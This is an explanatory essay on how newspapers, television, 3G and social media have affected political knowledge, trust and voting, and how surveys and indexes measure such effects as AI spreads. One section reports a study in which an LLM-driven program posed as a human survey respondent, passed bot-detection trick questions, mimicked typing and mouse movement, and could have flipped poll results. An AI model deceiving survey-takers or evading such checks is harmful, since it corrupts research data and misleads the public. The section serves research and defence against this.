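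Newspaper closures may also make voting more partisan. Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway reported in 2018 that voters in American counties that had lost a newspaper became slightly less likely to choose a president from one party and a senator from the other. A plausible reason is that voters who know little about a local candidate rely on the party label.

Re-election rates would make a poor indicator of epistemic harm. Incumbents did better in Cincinnati's suburbs after a newspaper closed, but they also did better in Italy after one opened. Long-run American data show no clear effect.

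### Cable and the average that stayed put

By the early 2000s Americans had access to far more political information than in the 1960s, but the average person knew roughly as much about politics as before. *News vs. Entertainment* (Prior, 2005) attributes this to two opposite changes that offset each other in the average.

When there were only three networks, people decided to watch television and then chose the least bad programme. Every channel showed news in the early evening, so people with no interest in politics watched it and picked up the basics. Cable gave those people something else to watch at that hour, and gave people who liked news more of it.

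Prior tested this by surveying 2,358 Americans in 2002 and 1,650 of them again in 2003. They ranked ten kinds of programme, from soap operas to documentaries, and answered questions about politics. Half were indifferent to news and 5% liked it best. Among people with neither cable nor home internet, liking news made little difference to what they knew in 2003, after Prior allowed for what they had known a year earlier. Among people with both, those who liked news most knew about 27% more than those who disliked it. The knowledge gap between the most and least educated was about 9%.

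Prior's predictions for voting in the 2002 House elections show how an average can hide this. The table leaves out the 17% who ranked news fourth, and its last two rows can be calculated from the first two.

| | Neither cable nor internet | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to news or disliked it (53% of sample) | 69% vote | 64% vote |
| Ranked news in their top three (30% of sample) | 65% vote | 82% vote |
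| Average of the two groups | 68% | 71% |
| Gap (news followers minus the rest) | −4 points | +18 points |

The average alone would have shown a small improvement. The voting figures are too high, since respondents tend to claim votes they didn't cast and only about 40% of eligible Americans voted that year. This overreporting affects the gap only if news followers with cable exaggerate more than others do.

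People also choose whether to buy cable, so differences in access caused by geography would give better evidence of its effects. To address this, Prior controlled for each person's earlier knowledge and voting. He also found the same pattern for cable in most of the older surveys he checked, from 1996 to 2000. Internet access widened the gap in voting in some of those surveys but not the gap in knowledge.

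Researchers also need to measure how much each group knows, as well as the width of the gap between them. *Raising the floor or closing the gap?* points out that a gap can persist because nobody learns from the news or because everybody does.

### How long the effects took

People's choice of sources changed first. Evening radio ratings in New York fell by 60% to 80% between 1948 and 1951. In Halifax, Nova Scotia, radio listening dropped by about a third within a year of the first television broadcast.

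The American knowledge gap was already visible in 1952, three or four years after most of the early television stations opened. Nobody had asked the same questions in 1948, so the gap could have appeared sooner. The gap Prior measured between news followers and everyone else grew within a year, though many of these people had already had cable for a long time.

Changes in turnout took anywhere from one election to several decades. When a newspaper opened, turnout changed by the next presidential election, the earliest that data collected every four years could show an effect. In Canada, turnout fell after television arrived and stayed lower at later elections. In the United States, television's effect built up slowly, partly because households bought sets over several years. Gentzkow also assumed steady growth in his main estimates, so they could not have shown a sudden drop. His estimates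 of when the effect would wear off ranged from 6 to 93 years.

The slow effects were also the hardest to see. An ordinary survey of under two thousand people detected the move away from newspapers and radio, but estimating the effect on turnout took about 46,000 county election results. That effect was 0.2 points a year, so a pollster comparing two samples of 1,000 people would have had to wait about twenty years for a change larger than sampling error.

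But a change in which sources people use doesn't show whether harm will follow. Newspaper circulation fell in Canadian cities with either public or private television, but voter turnout fell only in districts with public television. Someone watching circulation figures in 1954 would have been equally worried about both, and would have had to look at what the new stations were broadcasting to know where the worry was justified.

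## What mobile internet and social media changed

Fast mobile internet reached the world's regions at different times, just as television reached Norwegian communities years apart because of the mountains. Third-generation (3G) networks were the first on which people could freely browse the web and watch or upload video from a phone, and social media spread with them. In 2007 the world had 4 active mobile broadband subscriptions for every 100 people, and by 2018 it had 70. Economists have used this expansion to measure changes in confidence in government over a decade. Other researchers have paid people to give up social media for a few weeks. The two approaches give different answers, for reasons that matter when measuring the effects of AI.

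### Ten years of 3G

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined network maps with Gallup World Poll interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They calculated the share of each region's population with 3G coverage each year. They then compared how opinion changed where coverage grew quickly and where it grew slowly, allowing for income, unemployment and other differences.

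Gallup asked people whether they had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in the government. Opinion worsened on all four questions as 3G spread. In the average region, coverage reached another 39% of the population over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share who thought corruption was widespread by 1.4 points, from 77%. On a combined measure of the four answers, the decline was as large as the one associated with a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

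Phone companies might have built 3G networks first where people were already turning against the government. To check, Guriev and colleagues looked at 452 regions where 3G coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a single year. Approval of the government fell just after the jump and showed no trend before it. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, did not lower approval.

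They also estimated the effect using lightning, which damages network equipment and slows construction, mainly in poorer countries. Regions with frequent lightning therefore got 3G later for a reason unrelated to politics. This method gave a larger effect, equivalent to that of a 4.6-point rise in unemployment. The larger figure mostly reflects poorer countries, where people may have had fewer other sources of political news.

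### Whether the fall was a harm or a correction

The loss of confidence was a harm only if the governments had deserved that confidence. The study can't settle this for each government, but it allows a rough test of whether trust was calibrated, because Guriev and colleagues had a measure of corruption that didn't depend on public opinion. The measure is the share of the Economist Intelligence Unit's reports on each country, written for investors, that dealt with corruption.

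When that measure of actual corruption rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who thought their government clean fell by 2.9 points in regions with full 3G coverage. In regions without 3G it fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance. People with mobile internet therefore responded much more to actual corruption than people without it. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of 11.5 million documents about offshore companies, had a similar effect. Outside the poorest countries, 3G raised perceptions of corruption more after the leak than before it, and the more often a country's companies appeared in the leak, the larger this increase was.

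In the eight least corrupt countries (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), 3G raised approval of the government. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* estimates that the usual drop in approval was reversed in about a tenth of the world's countries, and suggests that people there may have learned how much worse other governments were.

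3G had no effect on confidence in government where governments censored the internet, although it brought more people online. This suggests the effect elsewhere came from what people could read and watch online. But people in countries that censor the internet may also be less willing to criticise the government to an interviewer, which would hide any fall in confidence. The effect was stronger than average where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television. 3G did not make people gloomier in general. Their satisfaction with life did not change, and neither did their confidence in the local police, whose work they can see for themselves.

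These findings suggest a correction, but some results don't fit. Approval fell at every level of corruption except in the cleanest countries. If people had held unbiased views before and then received unbiased information, some governments would have gained as much approval as others lost. Guriev and colleagues offer two explanations for the average fall. Newspapers and broadcasters may have flattered governments before 3G, in which case people's views became more accurate. Or social media may spread bad news about any government more readily than good news, in which case only some of the loss of confidence was deserved. The size of the average fall is compatible with either explanation.

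European election results add to the doubt that mobile internet only informed voters about corruption. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 countries, the spread of 3G over a decade lowered the ruling party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points and turnout by 2 points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while the rest of the opposition, including the Greens, gained nothing. Voters who had only learned that their government was corrupt could have turned to any opposition party.

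The populists' gains may not have depended on false beliefs. FREE Policy Briefs describes experiments in which fact-checks corrected people's beliefs about populists' claims but did not change their voting intentions. Election results also changed more than opinion surveys did. For Europe as a whole, the estimated effect on government approval was close to zero, and approval clearly fell only among rural residents.

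The growing doubts about corruption therefore look mostly deserved, because they followed actual corruption.

### What 496 articles found

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence...*, collected 496 articles on digital media and democracy. They recorded the direction of 354 associations between digital media use and ten political outcomes, and classed each as good or bad for democracy. Only 24 articles could support causal claims, and their findings mostly matched those of the other articles.

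| Outcome | Usual direction as digital media use rises | Evidence from the causal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | Up | Mostly up |
| Political knowledge | Up in most studies, down in a sizeable minority | Mostly up |
| Trust in institutions and media | Down | Mostly down |
| Polarization | Up | Mostly up, though one Facebook experiment found a fall |
| Support for populists | Up | Mostly up |

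Participation can rise while trust falls, as when people protest against a government they no longer believe. Among the exceptions on knowledge, one of the causal studies found that social media users came to expect important news to reach them without their looking for it, and knew less as a result.

The good effects appeared mostly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia. The harmful ones appeared mainly in Europe and the United States, and partly in Russia. Some of this contrast may come from what researchers chose to study. In established democracies, causal studies of participation mostly covered voting, while elsewhere they covered protest.

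Whether mobile internet and social media caused harm also depends partly on how one interprets a fall in trust. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues treated it as harmful in established democracies, but left the question open for the causal studies of authoritarian countries, where it may be a step towards freedom. The 3G results suggest leaving the question open for all countries, since elected governments can also be less honest than voters think.

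Counting good and bad associations doesn't measure their size, and the count depends on what researchers publish. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues asked for unpublished studies and received none that qualified. Only 13 of the 354 measurements came from preregistered studies. For outcomes such as participation, trust and knowledge, studies that shared their data reported 19 good associations and 14 bad ones, compared with 103 and 33 in studies that didn't. The favorable findings may therefore be somewhat overstated.

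Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025), in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence..."*, repeated the review and added 110 papers published up to March 2024. They found a few minor coding errors and confirmed the main results. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* quotes Oswald as still asking, "What causes what?", a question that more correlations of the same kind can't answer.

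### Paying people to leave

Experiments can measure how social media affects individuals. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the US presidential election, all of whom spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for one. The comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Academics ran the study with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

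| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Knowing which recent news events had happened | −0.10 |
| Telling true statements from circulating falsehoods | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Favouring one's own party over the other | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Polarization on issues | Between −0.04 and +0.04 |
| Believing the election legitimate | Between −0.04 and +0.04 |
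| Trust in political information on Facebook | −0.04 |
| Political participation | −0.17 |

People who left were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, but also less likely to believe that millions of ballots were fraudulent. A survey that counted only false beliefs would have recorded an improvement, although these people knew less about the news. Participation fell mostly because they posted about politics and signed petitions online less. Neither turnout nor trust in other news sources changed detectably.

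The effect on polarization is small but hard to dismiss. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If five weeks off Facebook really reduced that preference by 0.03 standard deviations, it undid about a year and a half of growth. In an earlier trial of 2,897 people, before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving one platform made less difference in 2020 because politics was so hard to avoid.

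Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to get those 19,857 participants, so about one in 530 took part. Weighting the sample by race, party, education and Facebook activity helps it resemble Facebook's users. But people who will give up Facebook for $150 may differ in other ways from those who won't.

### Changing the feed

Other teams in the same collaboration kept people on the platforms and changed what they saw. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists three such experiments, which the teams published in July 2023. About 23,000 Facebook users took part in each for three months around the election.

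| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on knowledge | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, with no ranking by algorithm | More political and more untrustworthy content, less incivility | None detected | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Much less political news | Less knowledge of the news | None detected |
| About a third less from like-minded sources | More varied sources | No change in belief in false claims | None detected |

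These results don't show that the feed is harmless. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that people with the newest-first feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) reported that Meta's emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election reduced the untrustworthy news in it, so the comparison group was not seeing the usual feed.

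In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a larger effect than the Meta experiments had found. In their experiment, 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down in their feeds. After ten days, feelings about the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, becoming warmer when these posts were moved down and colder when they were moved up. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the effect was larger partly because the extension acted on the posts themselves, so friends' feeds mattered less.

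They also describe a second experiment on X, in which people who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithm changed their political opinions, but people who switched the algorithm off did not. A likely reason is that people follow some accounts because the algorithm recommends them, and keep following those accounts after they switch it off.

### Why weeks and a decade disagree

In the 3G study, going from no to full coverage lowered the share of people who thought their elections were honest by 7.9 percentage points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook changed belief in the legitimacy of the 2020 election by no more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The studies asked different questions, and 3G brought much more than Facebook, but a gap this large needs explaining.

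Some of the difference in findings comes from where the studies were done. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 3G detectably lowered approval of government only among rural residents, and the Facebook trial took place in the United States. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a planned trial in 23 countries, which aims to ask more than 8,000 people to cut back on social media for two weeks and to measure what they know about the news. This trial should show how much the country matters. But like the American trials, it will be short, and people outside the trial will stay online.

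Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why the second feature matters. He writes about teenagers' mental health, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose using social media lowers a resident's confidence in the government by 1 point, and living among users lowers it by another 3 points, because friends pass on what they read and newspapers and politicians adapt. The table shows the resident's confidence in each situation.

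| | Nobody else uses it | Everybody else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Resident doesn't use it | 50 | 47 |
| Resident uses it | 49 | 46 |

A trial that pays this one resident to quit social media measures a gain of 1 point, from 46 to 47. The arrival of social media lowered the resident's score by 4 points, from 50 to 46. Both figures are correct, but the 1-point figure would help the resident decide whether to quit, while the 4-point figure describes what happened to the town.

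Real spillovers can be large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook showed Americans a message about voting, along with which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Guriev and colleagues found spillovers even to people without the internet. In March 2017 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny released a film on YouTube about corruption by the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev. No Russian television channel mentioned the film, but two weeks later 9.6% of people who had never used the internet had seen or heard of it.

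Social media also changes how institutions behave. News outlets may publish more negative stories because people share them more, and someone who has left Facebook still reads those stories. Politicians change how they campaign. Jair Bolsonaro, who had almost no free television time in Brazil's 2018 presidential election, campaigned mostly on WhatsApp and won. An experiment in which a few thousand people leave Facebook for five weeks can't measure these effects, because newspapers and parties don't change their habits that quickly or in response to so few people.

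Leaving a platform also does not necessarily undo the effects of joining it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of paying long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, opinions about a president that people formed over four years on Facebook are unlikely to disappear in five weeks without it.

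These problems will usually make a trial's estimated effects too small, though not always. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reported that people who left Facebook in the same short American trial felt better by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The long study found that a decade of 3G had no detectable effect on life satisfaction, though life satisfaction isn't the same thing as mood.

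Small effects in trials therefore neither rule out large effects on a society nor provide evidence of them. That evidence has to come from studies of whole populations, which have their own weaknesses. The 3G study can't separate the effects of Facebook from those of YouTube, or the effects of news from those of entertainment. Like the television studies, it compares places, so it would miss an effect that reached all of them at once. When Guriev and colleagues compared only regions of the same country in the same year, the estimated effect was smaller. That could be because the comparison left out some nationwide effects of 3G, or because it removed the influence of unrelated national events that happened at the same time.

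### Which design comes closer to AI

The 3G study is a better model than short trials for measuring AI's effects on a population. Most people who use chatbots started within the past few years and still use them, so the study needs to measure the long-term effects of adopting them. AI also affects people who don't use it, for example when a local news site loses the visits that paid for its reporting. A trial that takes away someone's chatbot for two weeks mostly measures how that person copes without it. Short trials are still the best way to measure a chatbot's immediate effect on its users, such as whether they stop saying "I don't know".

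For generative AI, Felton suggests a design between the two, in which researchers randomly assign whole groups. They could give a chatbot to everyone in ten towns and to nobody in ten similar ones, then follow both sets for several years. If 2 of the 3 points of spillover in the table came from neighbours and 1 from national newspapers and politicians, this trial would measure an effect of 3 points, while a trial that randomized individuals would measure 1.

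Group trials are expensive because they need many groups. If neighbours strongly influence one another, twenty towns of 1,000 people provide closer to twenty independent observations than 20,000. The comparison towns would also have to go without the chatbot for the whole trial, and people who have never used the technology become harder to find every year.

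## How far surveys and combined indexes can be relied on

Researchers running a trial in ten towns would still have to measure what residents know and whom they trust, usually by asking them. The changes these surveys have to detect are small. A decade of 3G lowered confidence in national governments by 2.5 points, and an ordinary fault in a survey can shift its results by more than that in a single year.

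### Errors that look like trends

In 1940 pollsters asked one sample of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and 62% said it should not. When they asked another sample whether it should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes. The two questions are logically the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

Identical wording keeps survey results comparable from year to year only while the words keep their meaning. Yariv Tsfati and colleagues found in 2023 that people who answer questions about trust in "the media" mostly have mainstream outlets in mind. If more of them start to think of TikTok or a chatbot's summary, reported trust will change even if nobody's opinion of any outlet does.

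Translation causes the same problem between countries. The World Values Survey asks whether most people can be trusted. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel reported in 2011 that people in countries such as China understand "most people" as a narrower circle than people in rich Western countries do. Someone in China who says yes may be thinking mainly of people they know.

People who have lost interest in public affairs are also less likely to answer surveys about them. Suppose 30% of a town avoids the news, and avoiders are half as likely as other residents to take part in an online poll. The poll will put avoidance at about 18%. If the true figure then rises to 40% while avoiders become only a third as likely to take part, the poll will again show 18%. Pollsters correct their samples for age, sex and education, but this doesn't help if the avoiders who take part differ from those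 who don't.

A change in how pollsters reach people can also look like a change in opinion. In 2014 the Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or online. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average. People tend to describe themselves more cheerfully to an interviewer than online, so moving a poll online could produce an apparent sudden fall in public mood. Pollsters can correct for this by running both methods side by side for at least a year and measuring the gap.

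Some survey questions measure alarm rather than experience. *Trust Under Threat* (2025) reports a survey of 438 researchers by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, in which 72% expected the global information environment to get worse, up from 54% in 2023. That share would rise if conditions were deteriorating, but also if researchers were reading more pessimistic papers.

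Ordinary respondents face a similar difficulty when a pollster asks how often they see false news, because many have learned from politicians to call unwelcome coverage fake. Asking about one recent event, such as the last time they found out that something they had believed was false, would at least tie the answer to an experience.

### Machines that answer surveys

All these errors concern surveys answered by people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to test whether it could pass as a human respondent. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model and answered as an invented person with a set age, education, income, party and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. It also paused as if reading, moved the mouse and made typing mistakes.

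Survey companies use trick questions to catch bots and inattentive people. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at such questions. On one question, humans were supposed to type the number 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but nearly impossible for people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

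Westwood then calculated how many fake answers would have changed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 would have reversed which candidate was ahead. This is less serious than it sounds, because a one-point lead in a sample that size is 16 people, and chance alone often produces a lead that small. A false lead outside the margin of error would be more serious, and would have taken 55 to 97 fake answers, or about 3% to 6% of the sample.

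In *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), five survey researchers object that a program that can finish a survey can't necessarily corrupt a real one, because it would also have to join a company's panel, keep up a believable identity over many surveys and get past checks on devices and accounts. They also say that Westwood did not release the code, so nobody can repeat the test. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another has advised it. Four of the five also worked on *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the main association of American pollsters.

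Prolific has since funded a study of how common this is. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a person. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, while the chatbots that the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged answers therefore probably came from the crude scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades.

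In a trial, Prolific's detection tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and cleared all 124 that people had completed. But Prolific chose the five AI systems in the trial, so the result is weak evidence that the tool would catch a program built to evade it. Outside researchers can't test the tool, which Prolific hasn't released, or inspect Westwood's program, even though Prolific's results are the best evidence against that program's spread. Fully automated respondents were probably rare on good panels when Prolific looked, but that may not last. Gordon, the study's lead author, would not predict even a couple of months ahead.

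For now, people who cheat are a larger problem for online surveys than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found a global trade in surveys, with people buying and selling worker accounts. Many apparent bots were people abroad with little English.

Honest participants also use chatbots to help them answer. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34% said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that in a pilot for another study, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page that asked for a written answer, though some may have had innocent reasons. The main study then added "I am not a robot" checks, which stopped 0.2% of participants. These checks can't detect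 a real person with a chatbot open in another window.

### What AI answers do to the measures

Answers that people write with AI look human but carry "model-shaped distortions", according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. This is a problem for tracking AI's effect on the public, because the distortion grows with AI use.

Suppose respondents get half of a pollster's factual questions right unaided, and a chatbot gets 90% right. If 10% of respondents use a chatbot to answer the survey one year and 30% do so two years later, the average score will rise from 54% to 62% although nobody has learned anything. The share answering "I don't know" would probably fall as well, and written answers would become more alike.

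Error correlation is more robust, because a few machine answers would not raise it enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose a large public has an error variance of 1 and an error correlation of 0.1, and some respondents copy a single AI whose error variance is 0.5 and whose errors are unrelated to the public's. The measured correlation is 0.09 if 10% of respondents copy the AI, 0.11 if 30% do, and 0.20 if 50% do.

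What a survey should measure is also debatable. Someone who always asks a chatbot before acting will act on its answer, so a survey that forbids them to ask it measures knowledge they never use. The best course is to ask some questions where people can't look things up and others where they may, and report the two sets of results separately.

Pollsters can keep out fake respondents by choosing the participants themselves. Westwood expects polls that draw telephone numbers or home addresses at random to be largely immune, while polls that anyone can join through a link are the most exposed. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology to verify human participation already exists and that only the will is lacking. But unless an interviewer is present, a real person can still consult a chatbot, even if they were randomly selected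 and verified as human.

### The Epistemic Vulnerability index

Researchers often combine several survey questions into one score, partly because a mistake in any single question then matters less. The political scientist Julien Labarre published such a score in 2024, the Epistemic Vulnerability index, which covers 20 Western democracies. It is unusual in leaving out whether people believe falsehoods. Its three components are:

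- Perceived exposure to disinformation, from a question about how often people come across news they think is false.
- Distrust of the professional news media.
- Disorientation, the share of people who doubt that they can tell facts from falsehoods.

Labarre averaged the answers in each country, then converted each average into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean of the 20 countries. The index is the sum of these three numbers, so a higher score means greater vulnerability. It runs from −5.19 in Finland to 3.92 in Hungary, with Denmark second lowest at −4.72. The United States, at 2.47, is the fourth most vulnerable.

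| Country | Perceived exposure | Distrust | Disorientation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | −2.22 | −1.61 | −1.36 | −5.19 |
| Denmark | −0.92 | −1.86 | −1.95 | −4.72 |
| Sweden | −1.47 | −1.21 | 0.84 | −1.83 |
| Romania | 0.46 | 0.52 | −1.31 | −0.33 |
| Portugal | −0.41 | −0.77 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| Hungary | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 3.92 |

Labarre reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81. Alpha measures how closely the parts of a score rise and fall together. For k standardised parts with an average correlation of r, alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Here the correlations are 0.81 between exposure and distrust, 0.49 between distrust and disorientation, and 0.46 between exposure and disorientation. Their average is 0.59, which gives an alpha of 0.81. Researchers usually accept an alpha above 0.7.

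A high alpha shows that the parts of an index have something in common, but not what it is. Height, arm length and shoe size would also have a high alpha, but their sum would measure body size, not health. A high alpha doesn't prove that the data are good either, since the answers Westwood's program gave to one personality scale had an alpha of 0.99.

Parts of an index that are strongly correlated also add less information. By the formula for correlated judges, three parts with an average correlation of 0.59 carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Exposure and distrust overlap the most, perhaps because people who dislike the news media describe what they see there as false.

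### Testing the index

All three components measure perceptions, which the index uses as a proxy for the condition of a country's information. Disorientation is the most doubtful of them. Romania's score is good partly because Romanians are unusually confident that they can spot false news, and the index would be the same whether or not that confidence was justified. Swedes are much less confident than Danes, though the two countries rank close together on the other two components. The difference may be real, or the words for "confident" in the two questionnaires may have slightly different meanings.

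The American figures are the least comparable with the rest. The European figures come from a single telephone survey in 2018, and the American ones from Pew's online panel in 2019 and 2021. Europeans rated their trust in several kinds of media, while Americans answered one question about news organisations. Europeans had four options for rating their confidence in spotting falsehoods, and Americans had two. The United States has the highest perceived exposure of all 20 countries, which may be partly due to these differences in method.

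Labarre's charts also contain a discrepancy. The three American components plotted there add up to 1.64, not 2.47. The plotted disorientation figure is probably wrong, because the 20 totals add up to zero, as they should, only if the American total is 2.47. A total of 1.64 would rank the United States fifth instead of fourth.

The survey data come from one moment in each country, so they can't show whether the index is stable or how it responds to an election or a scandal, as Labarre acknowledges. All of the data happen to predate ChatGPT, so anyone who repeats the questions in the same form will have a baseline.

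The index draws on 36,775 respondents, but Labarre's statistical analysis has 20 cases because it counts each country once. More vulnerable countries tended to have more ideological polarization, more partisan media, stronger populist parties, fewer parties overall and smaller audiences for public television. Hostility between supporters of different parties was not associated with vulnerability.

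The main model explained 85% of the variation between countries. But with seven explanatory factors and only 20 countries, even random numbers would explain about 37% on average. The standard adjustment for the number of factors lowers the model's figure to 77%. The result for public television could be due to chance (p = 0.09 in one version and 0.07 in the other), so Labarre somewhat overstates it by calling it strong evidence.

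Labarre also used the model to calculate hypothetical scores for countries. If the United States had as many parties as the Netherlands, for example, its score would fall from 2.47 to −0.32. This shows how steep the relationship is, but it isn't a forecast, because countries with many parties differ from the United States in many other ways, and populists who tell their supporters to distrust journalists could be raising the index directly.

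### Whether agreement between rankings is reassuring

Labarre compared the index with a 2020 ranking of countries' resilience to online disinformation by Edda Humprecht, Frank Esser and Peter Van Aelst. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings match, was 0.916. Only 14 countries appear in both, and none of the six in Central and Eastern Europe is among them.

Two teams used mostly different measures and ranked countries in nearly the same order. The favourable reading is that both probably detected something real, and the sceptical one is that the new index adds little to the old one. Both include trust in news. The 2020 ranking also includes populism, polarization and the strength of public broadcasting, which Labarre found to go with vulnerability, so that finding partly restates the agreement between the two indexes.

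A third ranking, Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026), allows a harder test because it uses none of the components of Labarre's index. Press freedom makes up 40% of its score, education 45%, trust in other people 10% and online political participation 5%. Across the 20 countries in Labarre's index, the two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.80. They share the same top five countries but differ on others. Romania is ninth best in Labarre's index and nineteenth in the Sofia index, while the United States is seventeenth in Labarre's and tenth in the Sofia index.

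A country's exact position depends on how the index is built, although northern Europe comes out ahead regardless. Even that broad pattern may reflect wealth and well-run government in general. None of these comparisons checks an index against what people in each country know.

Esser, Solis and Chan (2026), in *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments*, reviewed ten published indexes for the International Panel on the Information Environment. Most of them rely on proxies, which are easier to measure than the thing of interest and may be structural (such as press laws), perceptual (such as trust) or behavioural. The review therefore advises reading the scores as "comparative diagnostics", not as estimates of how much disinformation a country has. It also warns against reading too much into rankings and recommends checking several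 indexes against one another. Esser co-wrote the 2020 ranking and so has a stake in such work.

Direct measurement is possible, but it covers less than surveys and combined indexes do. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (Vincent and Crisan, 2026) describes a study of posts on six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. According to the results in Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), samples from TikTok, X and YouTube contained more problematic than credible content, whereas in the first round only X's did. After adjusting for audience size, accounts on X that repeatedly posted falsehoods got about 10 times as much engagement as credible ones, up from about 4 times in the first round. Unlike survey answers, these counts can't be affected by people's moods, but they don't measure what people thought of the posts.

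Indexes can also be slow to show change. A fifth of the weight in the 2026 Media Literacy Index comes from press freedom scores that Freedom House stopped publishing in 2017, and another 40% comes from school tests that pupils took in 2022, so most of the score can't reflect any effect of chatbots.

### Two countries with the same total

Suppose a researcher calculates Labarre's index for two invented countries, Arvia and Belmora, in 2025 and again in 2028.

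| | Perceived exposure | Distrust | Disorientation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia, 2025 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Arvia, 2028 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Belmora, 2025 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Belmora, 2028 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The index is 0 in all four rows. People in Arvia have become less sure that they can spot fakes and have come to trust their newspapers more, which is a sensible response to better fakes if the newspapers are good. People in Belmora have stopped trusting newspapers and become surer of their own judgment, perhaps because an assistant now gives them a confident answer to everything. Anyone worried about AI would want to know about Belmora right away, but the index doesn't show these changes.

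Real countries can also have nearly equal scores at a single moment for different reasons. Romania and Portugal score almost the same in Labarre's index, but Romanians distrust the news and trust themselves, while the Portuguese do the reverse. In the Media Literacy Index, Turkey scores 30 and Moldova 31. Turkey has the lowest press freedom of the 41 countries and fairly good schools, while Moldova has a freer press and much weaker test results. Their near tie depends on the weights. If the institute moved ten points of weight from reading tests to press freedom, Turkey would fall to 26 and Moldova would rise to 32.

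Labarre's method has a further drawback for tracking AI, which is reaching all 20 countries at about the same time. Each score shows a country's position relative to the others, so if disorientation rose by ten points everywhere, no country's score would change. Keeping the first year's averages as a fixed reference point would solve this. *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (Wanless, Lai and Hicks, 2025) makes the general point that measuring how a system has changed requires knowing its earlier state.

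### When to keep the measures apart

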